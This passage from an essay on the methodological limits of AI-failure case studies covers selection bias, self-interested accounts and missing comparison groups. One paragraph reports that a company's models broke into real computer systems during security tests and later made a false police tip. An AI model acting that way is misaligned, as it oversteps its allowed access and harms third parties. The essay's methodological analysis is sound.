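The same difficulty affects any claim about makeup. If nine of ten well-known failures came from mostly male teams, we could conclude nothing from this without knowing how many products such teams had released. If they had released nine tenths of all products, their failure rate would be the same as everyone else's. A collection of public failures also leaves out problems caught before launch. When a colleague notices in time that a product fails for people with dark skin, the team corrects it and usually has no reason to tell anyone, so mixed teams might do this often without any public record.

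Only harms that somebody eventually found can become cases. What people find depends on how they search, and a harm that nobody thinks to search for can remain in the records indefinitely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 records found three occasions on which the company's models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The search missed a fourth because it overlooked a set of tests with internet access. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Less than three weeks after publishing that result, it discovered the false police tip, a different and milder kind of misbehaviour.

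Accounts of these cases also reflect the interests of the people giving them. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated themselves, and a company may find it less embarrassing to admit to a missing test than to a culture that discourages objections. Former employees and campaigners have reasons to emphasise the warnings that managers ignored. Warnings also look clearer in hindsight, and "slightly off" seems significant now only because the update failed.

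Finally, a single case has no comparison group. We can't rerun the ChatGPT release with a psychiatrist among the testers, or the Philadelphia test with a former detective. The follow-up audit of face-analysis products comes closest to having a comparison group, because it included Amazon and Kairos, which give some idea of how companies performed when the first audit hadn't publicly criticised them. But these two may have differed from the other three companies in many other ways, and the comparison is about the effect of public criticism rather than the makeup of the developers.

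Companies could make later cases more informative by recording each concern raised before a release, who raised it, what happened next and whether it proved justified. The record would have to include false alarms and the faults that staff corrected quietly. Researchers could then compare what people with different backgrounds and jobs noticed about the same product before anyone knew how it would turn out.
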